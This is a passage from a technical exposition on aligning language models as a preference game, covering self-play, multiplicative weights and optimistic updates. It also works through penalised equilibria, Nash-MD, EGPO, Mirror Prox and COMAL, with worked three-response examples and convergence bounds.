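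Swapping the players still flips the sign of the payoff, so the gap is again twice the best rival's payoff, 2 · max over π' of J(π', π), and it is zero exactly at the equilibrium of the penalised game. The best rival is now a mixture that gives each response y a probability proportional to μ(y) · e^(M(y, π)/τ), rather than a single response, because putting all the probability on y incurs a penalty of τ · log(1/μ(y)).

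A policy can have a gap of zero in one game and a nonzero gap in the other. With the 100 judges, a uniform μ and τ = 1, the penalised game has its equilibrium at about A 0.31, B 0.33 and C 0.36. This policy has a penalised gap of zero but an original gap of 0.18, and a rival that always answers C wins 54.4% of comparisons against it. The original equilibrium has an original gap of zero but a penalised gap of 0.14, because a rival that plays μ ties with it in the judges' comparisons and incurs no penalty. A method that targets the penalised equilibrium can therefore reduce its penalised gap to zero while its original gap levels off above zero. Both Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues observed this in their small games.

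The set of rivals also differs. Hu and colleagues take the maximum only over a chosen class of policies, such as those that give only responses the reference policy can give. Liu and colleagues use the same restriction. In principle, this excludes nothing for a language model that samples from its full output distribution, since every token has a positive probability at each step. But many systems cut off improbable tokens, and the restriction then excludes some rivals.

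Restricting the class further can hide a large gap. The toy model with one parameter θ, which gives A, B and C the scores 0, θ and 2θ, is an extreme case. At θ = 1.54 it answers A 4% of the time, B 17% and C 79%, and no other value of θ produces a policy that beats it, so its gap within the class is zero. But no policy in the class answers B more than a third of the time, and a rival from outside the class that always answers B wins 57.4% of comparisons against the θ = 1.54 policy. Against all possible rivals, that policy has a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.08 for the safest policy in the class.

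## Self-play: how one model playing itself closes the gap

A linear program can't list every response a language model could give, and training a separate opponent for each new version of a policy takes a lot of compute. Self-play avoids both problems. In each round, the model shifts probability towards the responses that do well against its own current responses. The average of its policies across rounds approaches the equilibrium, though the final policy may not. The proof uses regret, a concept from the theory of repeated decisions.

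### Regret

Suppose a learner chooses a policy in each of T rounds and then sees what every response would have earned in that round. Its regret, Reg(T), is the total payoff of the best single response in hindsight minus the learner's own total. For example, if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times, the best single response is paper, which would have won 50 rounds and lost 20, for a total of 30. A learner who earned 10 has a regret of 20.

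*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm as no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that Reg(T)/T shrinks towards zero. This has to hold for any sequence of payoffs, even one an adversary picks. Such algorithms exist because the learner only has to compete with a single response used in all T rounds, not with the best response in each round.

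### From regret to the duality gap

Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). It runs a no-regret algorithm in which the opponent in round t is the learner's own policy, π_t. Any policy π then has the loss −M(π, π_t), which means that its payoff is M(π, π_t). The regret is

Reg(T) = max over y of Σ M(y, π_t) − Σ M(π_t, π_t),

with both sums running over the T rounds. The second sum is zero, because every policy ties with itself.

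Now let π̄ be the average policy, which gives each response its average probability over the T rounds. The payoff of y against π̄ is the average of its payoffs against the individual policies, so Σ M(y, π_t) = T · M(y, π̄). Therefore

max over y of M(y, π̄) = Reg(T)/T, and DG(π̄) = 2 · Reg(T)/T.

If an algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most R, the best response to its average policy has a payoff of at most R/T, and the duality gap is at most 2R/T. The derivation works for any no-regret algorithm and doesn't assume that a reward function exists.

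### Why one player is enough

The usual way to solve a zero-sum game by learning is to train two players against each other. With language models, this requires keeping two large networks in memory and dealing with the instability of adversarial training.

In the preference game, the second player would be a copy of the first if both started with the same policy and used the same update. In round t, the first player's payoff for response y is M(y, q_t), where q_t is the second player's policy. The second player's payoff for y is −M(p_t, y), where p_t is the first player's policy, and this equals M(y, p_t) because M is skew-symmetric. When p_t and q_t are equal, both players get the same payoffs and make the same change, so their policies stay equal in every later round. If the algorithm makes random choices, Swamy and colleagues let both players share the random numbers.

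Most zero-sum games don't allow this. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The best reply to heads is heads for the first player and tails for the second, so two players who start with the same strategy soon need different ones.

### Multiplicative weights

The simplest no-regret algorithm for this game is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. It starts with equal probabilities and then sets

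π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^(η M(y, π_t)) / Z_t,

where the positive number η is the step size and Z_t rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The formula has the same form as the exact solution of standard RLHF. One round is equivalent to maximising a reward of M(y, π_t) with π_t as the reference policy and a penalty strength of 1/η. Unlike a fitted reward, this one changes whenever the policy does.

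In the example with 100 judges, the even mixture gives A a payoff of −0.067, B −0.033 and C 0.1. With η = 1, the first update multiplies their probabilities by 0.936, 0.967 and 1.105, and after rescaling they are 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | Its duality gap | KL(π* ‖ π_t) | Gap of the average policy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.200 |
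| 2 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.37 | 0.182 | 0.072 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.40 | 0.158 | 0.074 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0.11, 0.39, 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| 20 | 0.07, 0.68, 0.25 | 0.159 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| 30 | 0.25, 0.64, 0.11 | 0.274 | 0.132 | 0.044 |
| 40 | 0.45, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.016 |

C grows first because it is the best reply to the even mixture. B beats C, so B grows next and reaches 73% in round 24. A then grows because it beats B, and by round 40 C is rising again. The policy circles the equilibrium instead of approaching it, and its gap is larger in round 40 than at the start. But the average of the 40 policies is A 0.21, B 0.50 and C 0.29, very close to the equilibrium of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

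### How many rounds the guarantee needs

The update formula also gives a bound on regret. With n responses, each starts at probability 1/n, and after T rounds its probability is still at most one. Taking logarithms gives, for every y,

η · Σ M(y, π_t) ≤ ln n + Σ ln Z_t.

Z_t is the average of e^(η M(y, π_t)) over responses drawn from π_t. The payoffs in the exponent lie between −1 and 1 and average zero, and a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then shows that ln Z_t is at most η²/2. So

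Reg(T) ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

Raising the step size η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln n / T), which gives Reg(T) ≤ √(2T ln n). The duality gap of the average policy is then at most √(8 ln n / T), so guaranteeing a gap of at most δ takes 8 ln n / δ² rounds, and guaranteeing one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

For the three responses in the example, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 880 rounds. The run in the table got below 0.1 in nine rounds. The bound is much higher because it has to cover the worst possible payoffs.

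With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about n = 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The bound depends on ln n, which is only about 1,082, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 866,000 rounds. Swamy and colleagues use a looser regret bound, 4√(T ln n), which would require 6.9 million rounds.

But a trained model doesn't start from equal probabilities. For a rival that always gives response y, the proof works with ln(1/π_1(y)) in place of ln n. If the starting model gives each of the 100 tokens in y a probability of at least one third, that quantity is at most 110, and about 88,000 rounds are enough. This bound covers only rivals whose responses are already fairly likely under the starting model.

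Even 88,000 rounds may understate the work, because the bound assumes that the learner receives the payoff of every response in every round and updates each probability exactly. No computer can do that for 10^470 responses. Swamy and colleagues also consider a learner that receives the result of only one comparison per round. The gap of its average policy still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, but the proof relies on an algorithm called Exp3, whose standard regret bound grows with √n instead of √(ln n), which makes it useless for long texts. In practice, developers have to rely on a neural network to generalise from the few responses it samples to similar ones, which the theorem doesn't cover.

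Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks faster, almost in proportion to 1/T, if one option beats every other by more than some margin Δ and none of the others beats another by more than Δ. That bound grows in proportion to the number of options, so it too is of little use for a language model, which has a vast number of possible responses.

### Why the last policy need not converge

The circling in the table isn't caused by a badly chosen step size. Suppose some equilibrium π* has full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. Every response then ties with π*, as A, B and C do in the example, so M(π*, π_t) = 0 whatever π_t is. Substituting the update into the definition of the KL divergence gives

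KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = ln Z_t − η M(π*, π_t) = ln Z_t.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average of η M(y, π_t) over responses drawn from π_t is η M(π_t, π_t) = 0, so Z_t is at least e^0 = 1 and ln Z_t is at least zero. The divergence therefore never falls, and it rises in every round unless π_t is already an equilibrium, as the fourth column of the table shows.

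A smaller step size slows the drift without reversing it. Near the equilibrium in the example, a linear approximation with η = 1 gives a lap of about 36 rounds, with the distance from equilibrium growing by about 1.5% per round. Halving η doubles the number of rounds per lap but roughly halves the percentage growth per lap.

*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same divergence to show where such policies end up. A policy whose divergence from a full-support equilibrium is large enough must give some response a probability close to zero. In the example, the policy would eventually give nearly all its probability to one response for many rounds, then switch to the response that beats it.

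The last policy does converge on a prompt with a Condorcet winner that beats every other response. The winner has a positive payoff against any policy that sometimes gives a different response, so its probability rises towards one if the step size is small enough. The last policy fails to converge on exactly those prompts where the equilibrium has to mix responses.

A developer could deploy the average policy instead, but reproducing it exactly requires storing every network from training. Chen and colleagues cite the enormous storage and computation required as a reason to look for methods whose last policy converges. Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, converges by adding a penalty that also moves the equilibrium.

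### The optimistic update

A small change to multiplicative weights makes the last policy converge without a penalty. The plain update responds to the payoffs of the round just played, but the policy has moved by the next round, so in a cycle it always reacts late and overshoots. The optimistic version assumes that payoffs will change by as much as they did last time:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) · exp( η [2M(y, π_t) − M(y, π_{t−1})] ).

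Cai and colleagues describe the result as counting the latest payoff twice, because the earlier corrections cancel in the sum over all rounds. With η = 1, near the equilibrium in the example, the distance to the equilibrium now shrinks by about 1.6% per round instead of growing by 1.5%, so it halves about every 44 rounds.

The average policy also improves faster. With η = 1/2, a regret bound that Cai and colleagues use for the optimistic update stays near 2 ln n regardless of the number of rounds, so the average policy's gap falls in proportion to 1/T. For 100-token responses, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 43,000 rounds instead of 866,000.

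In *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas gave the first proof that the last policy converges. They showed that the KL divergence from the equilibrium keeps falling until the policy nearly satisfies the conditions for an equilibrium. Their proof assumes the equilibrium is unique and gives no rate of convergence.

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues proved a convergence rate for the preference game. The result requires that the step size times the largest margin be below one half and that at least one equilibrium have full support. The policy may still swing back and forth during an initial burn-in phase, but after that the divergence shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round, which is called linear convergence. Each further tenfold reduction in the gap then takes about the same number of rounds, instead of a hundred times as many.

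The full-support condition is very restrictive for a language model. It holds for A, B and C, but adding the widely disliked response D breaks it, because no equilibrium gives D any probability. The theorem does not apply to a model that can produce even one string of gibberish that loses to every other response, or to any prompt with a Condorcet winner that ties with no other response.

The burn-in phase can also be long. The bound on its length includes a factor equal to the square of the number of responses divided by the sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability. With ten responses, that probability is at most 0.1, so this factor is at least 10^8. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose, and their simulations support this. The gap fell linearly in every random game they simulated with ten responses, even though some of these games could violate the full-support condition.

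Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removes the condition by proving that, with a small enough constant step size, the last policy converges to an equilibrium even if there are several and none has full support. The result therefore covers a list that includes D, but it doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

The last policies can take very long to get close to equilibrium. For any number of rounds, there is a zero-sum game with only two choices per player in which the last policies still have a duality gap above a fixed constant. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace the delay to equilibria that give some choice a very small probability. The policy then spends many rounds giving almost no probability to one of the choices, during which each update brings it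 only slightly closer to equilibrium. They prove that for zero-sum games in general, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability shrinks. Chen and colleagues' bound grows only polynomially, but it covers only preference games and also depends on a second constant of the payoff table, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Cai and colleagues get a good last policy another way. Each player plays the running average of an optimistic learner's policies, so the last policy is the average itself. The gap shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/T at every round, with no burn-in phase and no condition on the equilibrium. For a language model, though, this requires training one network to reproduce the average, a difficulty that a convergent last policy was supposed to avoid.

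### Experiments with SPO

Swamy and colleagues tested a version of SPO that replaces the exact update with ordinary reinforcement learning. It scores each new attempt at a task by its average payoff against a queue of recent attempts and passes that score to a standard algorithm as the reward. Their baseline kept refitting a Bradley–Terry reward model on new comparisons as the policy changed, which makes it stronger than standard RLHF with a fixed reward model.

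In the first test, a population of three groups chose among three options, and each group cared about only one of the three pairs. The equilibrium is easy to calculate, so the researchers could measure each method's error. They varied the sizes of the groups and ran each method for 50 million steps. SPO's average choice over the whole run was almost exactly the minimax winner. The reward-model method usually ended up choosing a single option. Refitting the reward model more often should make the method behave more like SPO, but it made training unstable.

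The second test used Ant-v3, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preferences depended mainly on the direction in which the robot finished. Each direction lost to those up to 45 degrees ahead of it, creating a cycle around the full circle. A smaller part of the payoff rewarded distance from the start, up to a radius of 10. The exact equilibrium is unknown, but by symmetry it should weight all directions equally and stay away from the centre. During training, the robot's finishing point traced full circles with a radius of about 10.

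This matches the equilibrium only on average. At any one moment the robot apparently favoured a narrow range of directions, which other directions would beat. The sweep therefore looks like the last policy circling in the three-response example. It also shows a mismatch between the theorem, which is about the average policy, and the practical algorithm, which returns whichever policy from training does best on validation data.

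In other tasks, a known reward determined which attempt was better. SPO learned about as fast as the reward-model method or faster, even though these conditions favour a reward model. When the researchers reversed some of the preference labels at random, SPO matched the reward-model method in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise. The abstract's claim that SPO is robust to noisy preferences is stronger than these results support.

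SPO did better than training with a reward model when the goal was to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total reward from the last quarter of each attempt below a limit. The reward model scored each step without information about earlier steps, so it couldn't represent this preference. A reward model that scored whole attempts might have done better.

All of these were choice or control tasks, without prompts or text. The queue works only because every attempt is at the same task. A language model's response to one prompt can't be compared with its response to another, so the version of SPO for prompts draws at least two responses to each prompt and scores each one against the others. This takes more compute per prompt than using a reward model, which can score a response on its own.

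## How a penalty for leaving the reference policy changes the equilibrium

When the equilibrium has to mix responses, self-play with multiplicative weights cycles around it instead of converging. Penalizing both players for moving away from the reference policy μ stops the cycling, so the last policy can converge. But the policy it converges to differs from the original equilibrium, and some other policies can beat it.

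### The penalised game

Munos and colleagues use the preference probability P as the payoff and give the first player

P(π over π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ),

where P(π over π') is the share of comparisons that π wins. Each player pays τ times its own divergence from μ and receives the other player's payment. The two payoffs still sum to one, and a policy still gets 1/2 against a copy of itself. This is the penalised game from the discussion of duality gaps on a different scale. Since M = 2P − 1, a given τ here has the same effect as 2τ there.

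As before, the best response to a fixed opponent π' has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the probability of y proportional to μ(y) · e^(P(y over π')/τ). At equilibrium the policy is the best response to itself:

π_τ(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp( P(y over π_τ)/τ ).

Unlike the RLHF formula, this formula has the unknown policy on both sides, so the policy must be solved for, usually by repeated updates. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* calls the solution a quantal response equilibrium, an economists' term for an equilibrium in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

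### Why there is only one

The original game can have infinitely many equilibria, but Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one. A short argument shows why. Suppose two policies, π and ρ, both satisfy the formula. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives, for every y,

τ · [ln π(y) − ln ρ(y)] = P(y over π) − P(y over ρ) + a constant.

Now multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The left side becomes τ · [KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π)]. The right side becomes

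P(π over π) − P(π over ρ) − P(ρ over π) + P(ρ over ρ) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy. The players also cannot use different policies at equilibrium, because the swapping argument of Swamy and colleagues would then yield two different symmetric equilibria.

The penalty also removes the jump at 50%. With two responses, the formula reduces to

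π_τ(E)/π_τ(F) = μ(E)/μ(F) · exp( (P(E over F) − 1/2)/τ ).

If 51 of 100 judges prefer E to F and the reference policy μ gives each answer equally often, the original equilibrium always answers E. The penalised equilibrium answers E 73% of the time at τ = 0.01 and 50.5% of the time at τ = 0.5, so it still gives the minority's answer, but not in proportion to the votes. If μ instead gives F 90% of the time, the penalised equilibrium at τ = 0.01 gives F 77% of the time, although the majority prefers E.

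### The equilibrium in the example

For the 100 judges, the formula comes down to two equations:

- ln(a/c) = ln(μ(A)/μ(C)) + (b − 0.5)/(2τ)
- ln(b/c) = ln(μ(B)/μ(C)) + (0.2 − a)/(2τ)

As τ shrinks, the last terms force b towards 0.5 and a towards 0.2, their values in the original equilibrium. As τ grows, these terms vanish and the policy approaches the reference policy μ. The table gives the solutions for an even reference policy and for one that rarely answers B.

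| Reference policy (A, B, C) | τ | Penalised equilibrium (A, B, C), rounded | Strongest rival | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0.5 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 | always C | 54.4% |
| one third each | 0.05 | 0.19, 0.43, 0.38 | always B | 51.0% |
| one third each | 0.01 | 0.19, 0.49, 0.32 | always B | 50.3% |
| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.37, 0.02, 0.60 | always C | 59.2% |
| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.03, 0.18, 0.79 | always B | 57.5% |
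| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.13, 0.48, 0.39 | always B | 51.9% |

In the fifth row, the reference policy almost never answers B, the only response that beats C. Raising B's probability therefore incurs a large penalty, and C gets most of the probability. The resulting policy is further from the original equilibrium than the even mixture is.

A penalised equilibrium also gives some probability to every response that μ can produce. Suppose the even reference policy includes the widely disliked response D, so that each response starts at 25%. The original equilibrium never produces D, but the penalised one produces it about 13% of the time at τ = 0.5 and about 0.01% at τ = 0.05.

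### What remains of the guarantee

Liu and colleagues object that an equilibrium of this modified game no longer wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival. The size of the shortfall follows from the definition. No rival π gets more than 1/2 against π_τ in the penalised game, and rearranging that statement gives

P(π over π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ · ( KL(π ‖ μ) − KL(π_τ ‖ μ) ).

So π_τ still wins at least half the time against every rival, except possibly those further from μ than it is. In particular, it beats μ unless the two are identical.

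A rival that always gives the response y has a divergence of ln(1/μ(y)), so it wins with probability at most

1/2 + τ · ( ln(1/μ(y)) − KL(π_τ ‖ μ) ).

The protection is therefore weakest against responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the fifth row of the table, KL(π_τ ‖ μ) is 0.68. The bound on a rival's win rate is 50.2% if the rival always answers A or always answers C, and 66.2% if it always answers B. The true win rate of the rival that always answers B is 57.5%.

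For long texts the bound is often empty. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 40% under μ, the whole response has a probability of about 10^(−40), and ln(1/μ(y)) is about 92. With τ = 0.01 and KL(π_τ ‖ μ) = 10, the bound is 1.32, which rules out nothing. A bound above 1 doesn't prove that the policy actually loses, but the fixed point also gives the win rate exactly:

P(y over π_τ) = 1/2 + τ · ( ln(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π_τ ‖ μ) ).

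Suppose every judge prefers y to anything else the policy gives. The left side is then 1, so π_τ(y) must be e^60 times μ(y), or about 10^(−14). The penalised equilibrium would practically never answer y, although the original one always would. The formula multiplies the probabilities of all wordings that judges treat alike by the same factor, so the effect depends on the total probability μ gives to those wordings. The loss of protection is therefore serious for kinds of answer that the reference policy almost never gives, but much less so for one unusual wording of a common answer.

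### Why developers accept it

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is usually more accurate on responses like the ones it was trained on, and those often come from the reference policy. A developer may also need the trained model to stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

The response y illustrates the first reason. Suppose y is nonsense unlike anything the preference model has seen, and the model wrongly estimates that every judge would prefer it. Without a penalty, the equilibrium of the estimated preferences puts all its probability on y. With τ = 0.01, y appears about once in 10^14 responses, by the same arithmetic as before. The penalty depends only on how rare a response is under μ, so it suppresses a real improvement as much as an equally rare error.

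Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how quickly the estimates worsen as the policy moves away from μ, which we can't learn from the game itself. Errors near μ can matter too. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, keep the penalty but warn that a policy may still concentrate on responses whose narrow leads are indistinguishable from noise. To address this, they add an adversary that also picks the least favourable preference probabilities within a set distance of the estimates.

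### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD for the penalised game. It is a variant of mirror descent, the family of methods that includes multiplicative weights, and each step has three parts.

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture is geometric, meaning that it averages the logarithms of the probabilities: π_t^μ(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
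2. Find how often each response wins against this mixture, P(y over π_t^μ).
3. Raise the responses that do well, starting from the mixture: π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t^μ(y) · exp( η · P(y over π_t^μ) ).

For example, if μ is uniform, τ = 0.05, η = 5 and the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the mixture gives them about 0.234, 0.234 and 0.533. Against this mixture, A wins 40.2% of comparisons, B 51.8% and C 53.5%. The new policy gives them probabilities of about 0.14, 0.25 and 0.61.

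The method needs only two models, the current one and μ. For a language model, the mixture is approximate in practice, because rescaling it exactly would require summing over every possible response.

The central result is that each step satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The proof shows that the update offsets the error introduced by mixing in μ. Mixing shrinks the distance to π_τ by the factor 1 − ητ, but adds an error of up to ητ · [KL(π_τ ‖ μ) − KL(π_t^μ ‖ μ)]. The update in the third part reduces the distance by η · [P(π_τ over π_t^μ) − 1/2], apart from a term in η². This reduction is at least as large as the error because π_τ is the equilibrium of the penalised game. The argument requires the opponent to be the mixture, which is why Nash-MD plays against it rather than against π_t.

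With a constant step size, the last term leaves a floor: the bound never falls below 2η/τ. The floor is real, because π_τ is the best response to itself and Nash-MD responds to the mixture, so the update moves away from π_τ even when it starts there. In simulations with a fixed step size, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, saw Nash-MD level off in this way. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step size as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)) and obtain, after T steps,

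KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

At t = 0 this schedule makes ητ equal to 1, so the mixture is exactly μ and the starting policy has no effect. The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on the smallest probability in μ, which is an advantage for text, but it depends heavily on τ. At τ = 0.01, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 800,000 steps. Hoeffding's lemma, the inequality used to bound the regret of multiplicative weights, tightens the term 2η² to η²/8, which cuts the requirement to about 50,000 steps. Even then, with a divergence of 0.1, a rival's win rate against the resulting policy could be up to 22 percentage points higher than against π_τ.

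### Faster methods for the same equilibrium

Nash-MD is one of several methods that share the formula

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y over opponent) ),

and differ only in the opponent:

- Mirror descent on the penalised game uses the current policy, π_t.
- Nash-MD uses the mixture of π_t and μ.
- Extragradient methods use a trial policy, made by taking one mirror-descent step from π_t.
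- The proximal-point method uses the new policy, π_{t+1}, itself.

π_τ is an exact fixed point of mirror descent, so the step size doesn't need to shrink. Zhou and colleagues say only that the average policy converges, but Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy does too. If η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each step multiplies the last policy's divergence from π_τ by at most 1 − ητ/2. At τ = 0.01 and the largest allowed η, this bound guarantees that the divergence falls from 1 to 0.1 in about 23,000 steps.

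The step size has to be small because the payoffs are already out of date when the policy moves. The same lag makes unpenalised self-play spiral outwards. The proximal-point method avoids this by using the payoffs against the policy it is about to reach, but π_{t+1} then appears on both sides of the formula, so each step requires solving an equation. An extragradient method approximates the solution by taking a trial step, finding the payoffs against the trial policy, then returning to π_t and using those payoffs to take the real step. This doubles the number of payoff evaluations per step but allows much larger steps.

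EGPO applies this idea to language models. Zhou and colleagues prove that the divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per step, as long as η is at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, τ = 0.01 and the largest allowed η, a tenfold reduction takes about 460,000 steps. For the set of all texts, n is so large that the bound is useless.

*Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on n. Mirror Prox is another name for the extragradient method. In its exact form, the paper's algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, is the same update as EGPO with the step size written differently. The improvement comes from the analysis, which permits a far larger step. After N payoff evaluations, the divergence is of order (1 + 2τ)^(−N/2)/τ. At τ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, about 700 evaluations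 bring it to 0.1.

An evaluation here means measuring how often every response beats the current opponent, which takes many comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also show that noisy payoffs don't slow EGPO down but leave an error floor of 4σ² · ln(3n)/τ, where σ² measures the noise. With n = 1,000 responses and τ = 0.01, lowering this floor to 0.1 would take about 8,000 comparisons per response at each evaluation.

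EGPO's other contribution is practical. Many methods define each new policy as the minimum of some inner loss, and developers approximate that minimum with a few gradient steps, which the theory usually ignores. Zhou and colleagues instead take single gradient steps on a loss that compares two responses, y and y'. It squares the difference between

ln( π(y)μ(y') / (π(y')μ(y)) ) and [P(y over opponent) − P(y' over opponent)]/τ.

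If the opponent is π itself, these two quantities are equal for every pair exactly when π satisfies the fixed-point formula. If each response has its own parameter and the pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses, a gradient step on this loss is exactly an EGPO update. For language models, uniform sampling would produce mostly meaningless strings, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy with extra randomness instead.

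### Getting back to the original equilibrium

One way to recover the original guarantee is to make τ small. A rival response y has a win rate of at most 1/2 + τ · ln(1/μ(y)), which is 1/2 + τ · ln n if μ is uniform over n responses. Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 ln n) and show that EGPO's last policy then reaches a duality gap of at most ε in the original game, on the P scale. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. To limit every rival to a 51% win rate, ε must be 0.02, so τ is about 0.005 for three responses and about 0.000005 for the 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens.

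This result also requires μ to be uniform. A uniform distribution over texts produces almost nothing but gibberish, so the theorem does not recover the original equilibrium for the kind of reference policy that made the penalty useful.

COMAL, by Liu and colleagues, keeps τ fixed and moves the reference policy. In each round it solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Each round is a proximal-point step for the original game:

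π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) · exp( P(y over π_{t+1})/τ ).

Liu and colleagues show that the divergence from an original equilibrium π* never rises, whatever the value of τ. Substituting the formula into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = −[P(π* over π_{t+1}) − 1/2]/τ − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Neither term on the right can be positive, because π* wins at least half of its comparisons. Under multiplicative weights, the same quantity never fell when the equilibrium had full support.

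Starting from the even mixture with τ = 0.05, the first round gives the penalised equilibrium in the table's second row, and later rounds correct it:

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | Strongest rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19, 0.43, 0.38 | 51.0% |
| 2 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.19, 0.52, 0.29 | 50.5% |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.51, 0.29 | 50.4% |
| 5 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 50.1% |

Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, even with only approximate solutions to each round's game. Their theorem holds only under the same full-support condition as Chen and colleagues' convergence rate for unpenalised optimistic updates, so it doesn't cover an initial policy that can give D.

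The methods compare as follows, with n the number of responses and ε the duality gap on the P scale:

| Method | Equilibrium reached | Does the last policy converge? | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, no penalty | original | no, only the average | average policy's gap shrinks as 1/√T | exact payoffs |
| Nash-MD | penalised | yes | KL at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | shrinking step size, exact payoffs |
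| Mirror descent on the penalised game | penalised | yes | KL shrinks by 1 − ητ/2 per step | η at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), exact payoffs |
| EGPO | penalised | yes | KL shrinks by 1 − ητ per step | η at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1); noise leaves a floor |
| EGPO with tiny τ | original, to within ε | yes | about 1/(ηε) steps | uniform μ, exact payoffs |
| Nash Mirror Prox | penalised | yes | KL of order (1 + 2τ)^(−N/2)/τ | exact payoffs |
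| COMAL | original | yes | none proved for the rounds | an equilibrium with full support |

These proofs treat the policy as a list of separately adjustable probabilities, which a neural network is not.

Resetting the reference policy also removes the limit on how far training can move the policy. After several rounds, COMAL's penalty compares the policy with a recent version of itself, and nothing keeps the policy near the responses on which the preference model was accurate. A fixed penalty would have held the nonsense string to one response in 10^14, but with resets it could, over enough rounds, become the only response the model gives. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might drift too far and lose quality, though they report that training remained stable in their experiments.

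## When the preference probabilities are estimated from data

Most convergence proofs for self-play assume that the learner knows every preference probability. In practice, developers estimate these probabilities from a limited number of judgements, usually by training a preference model. They then look for an equilibrium π̂ of the game defined by the estimated payoffs M̂.

### When every estimate is nearly right

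Suppose every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one. Since π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, M̂(y, π̂) ≤ 0 for every response y. The true payoff M(y, π̂) can exceed the estimate by at most ε, because it is an average of payoffs that are each off by at most ε. The duality gap (twice the best rival's payoff) therefore satisfies

DG(π̂) ≤ 2ε.

If every preference probability is accurate to within 5 percentage points, then ε = 0.1 and no rival wins more than 55% of comparisons. If training stops early and leaves a gap of g in the estimated game, the true gap is at most g + 2ε.

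The bound can't be improved in general. If judges prefer E to F by 55 to 45 but the estimates show a tie, "always F" is an equilibrium of the estimated game, and its true gap is exactly 0.2. The gap is often smaller. In the example with 100 judges, suppose the estimated margins are 0.4 for A over B instead of 0.3, 0.1 for B over C instead of 0.2, and 0.4 for C over A instead of 0.5. The estimated equilibrium is then A 0.11, B 0.44 and C 0.44, with a true gap of 0.11.

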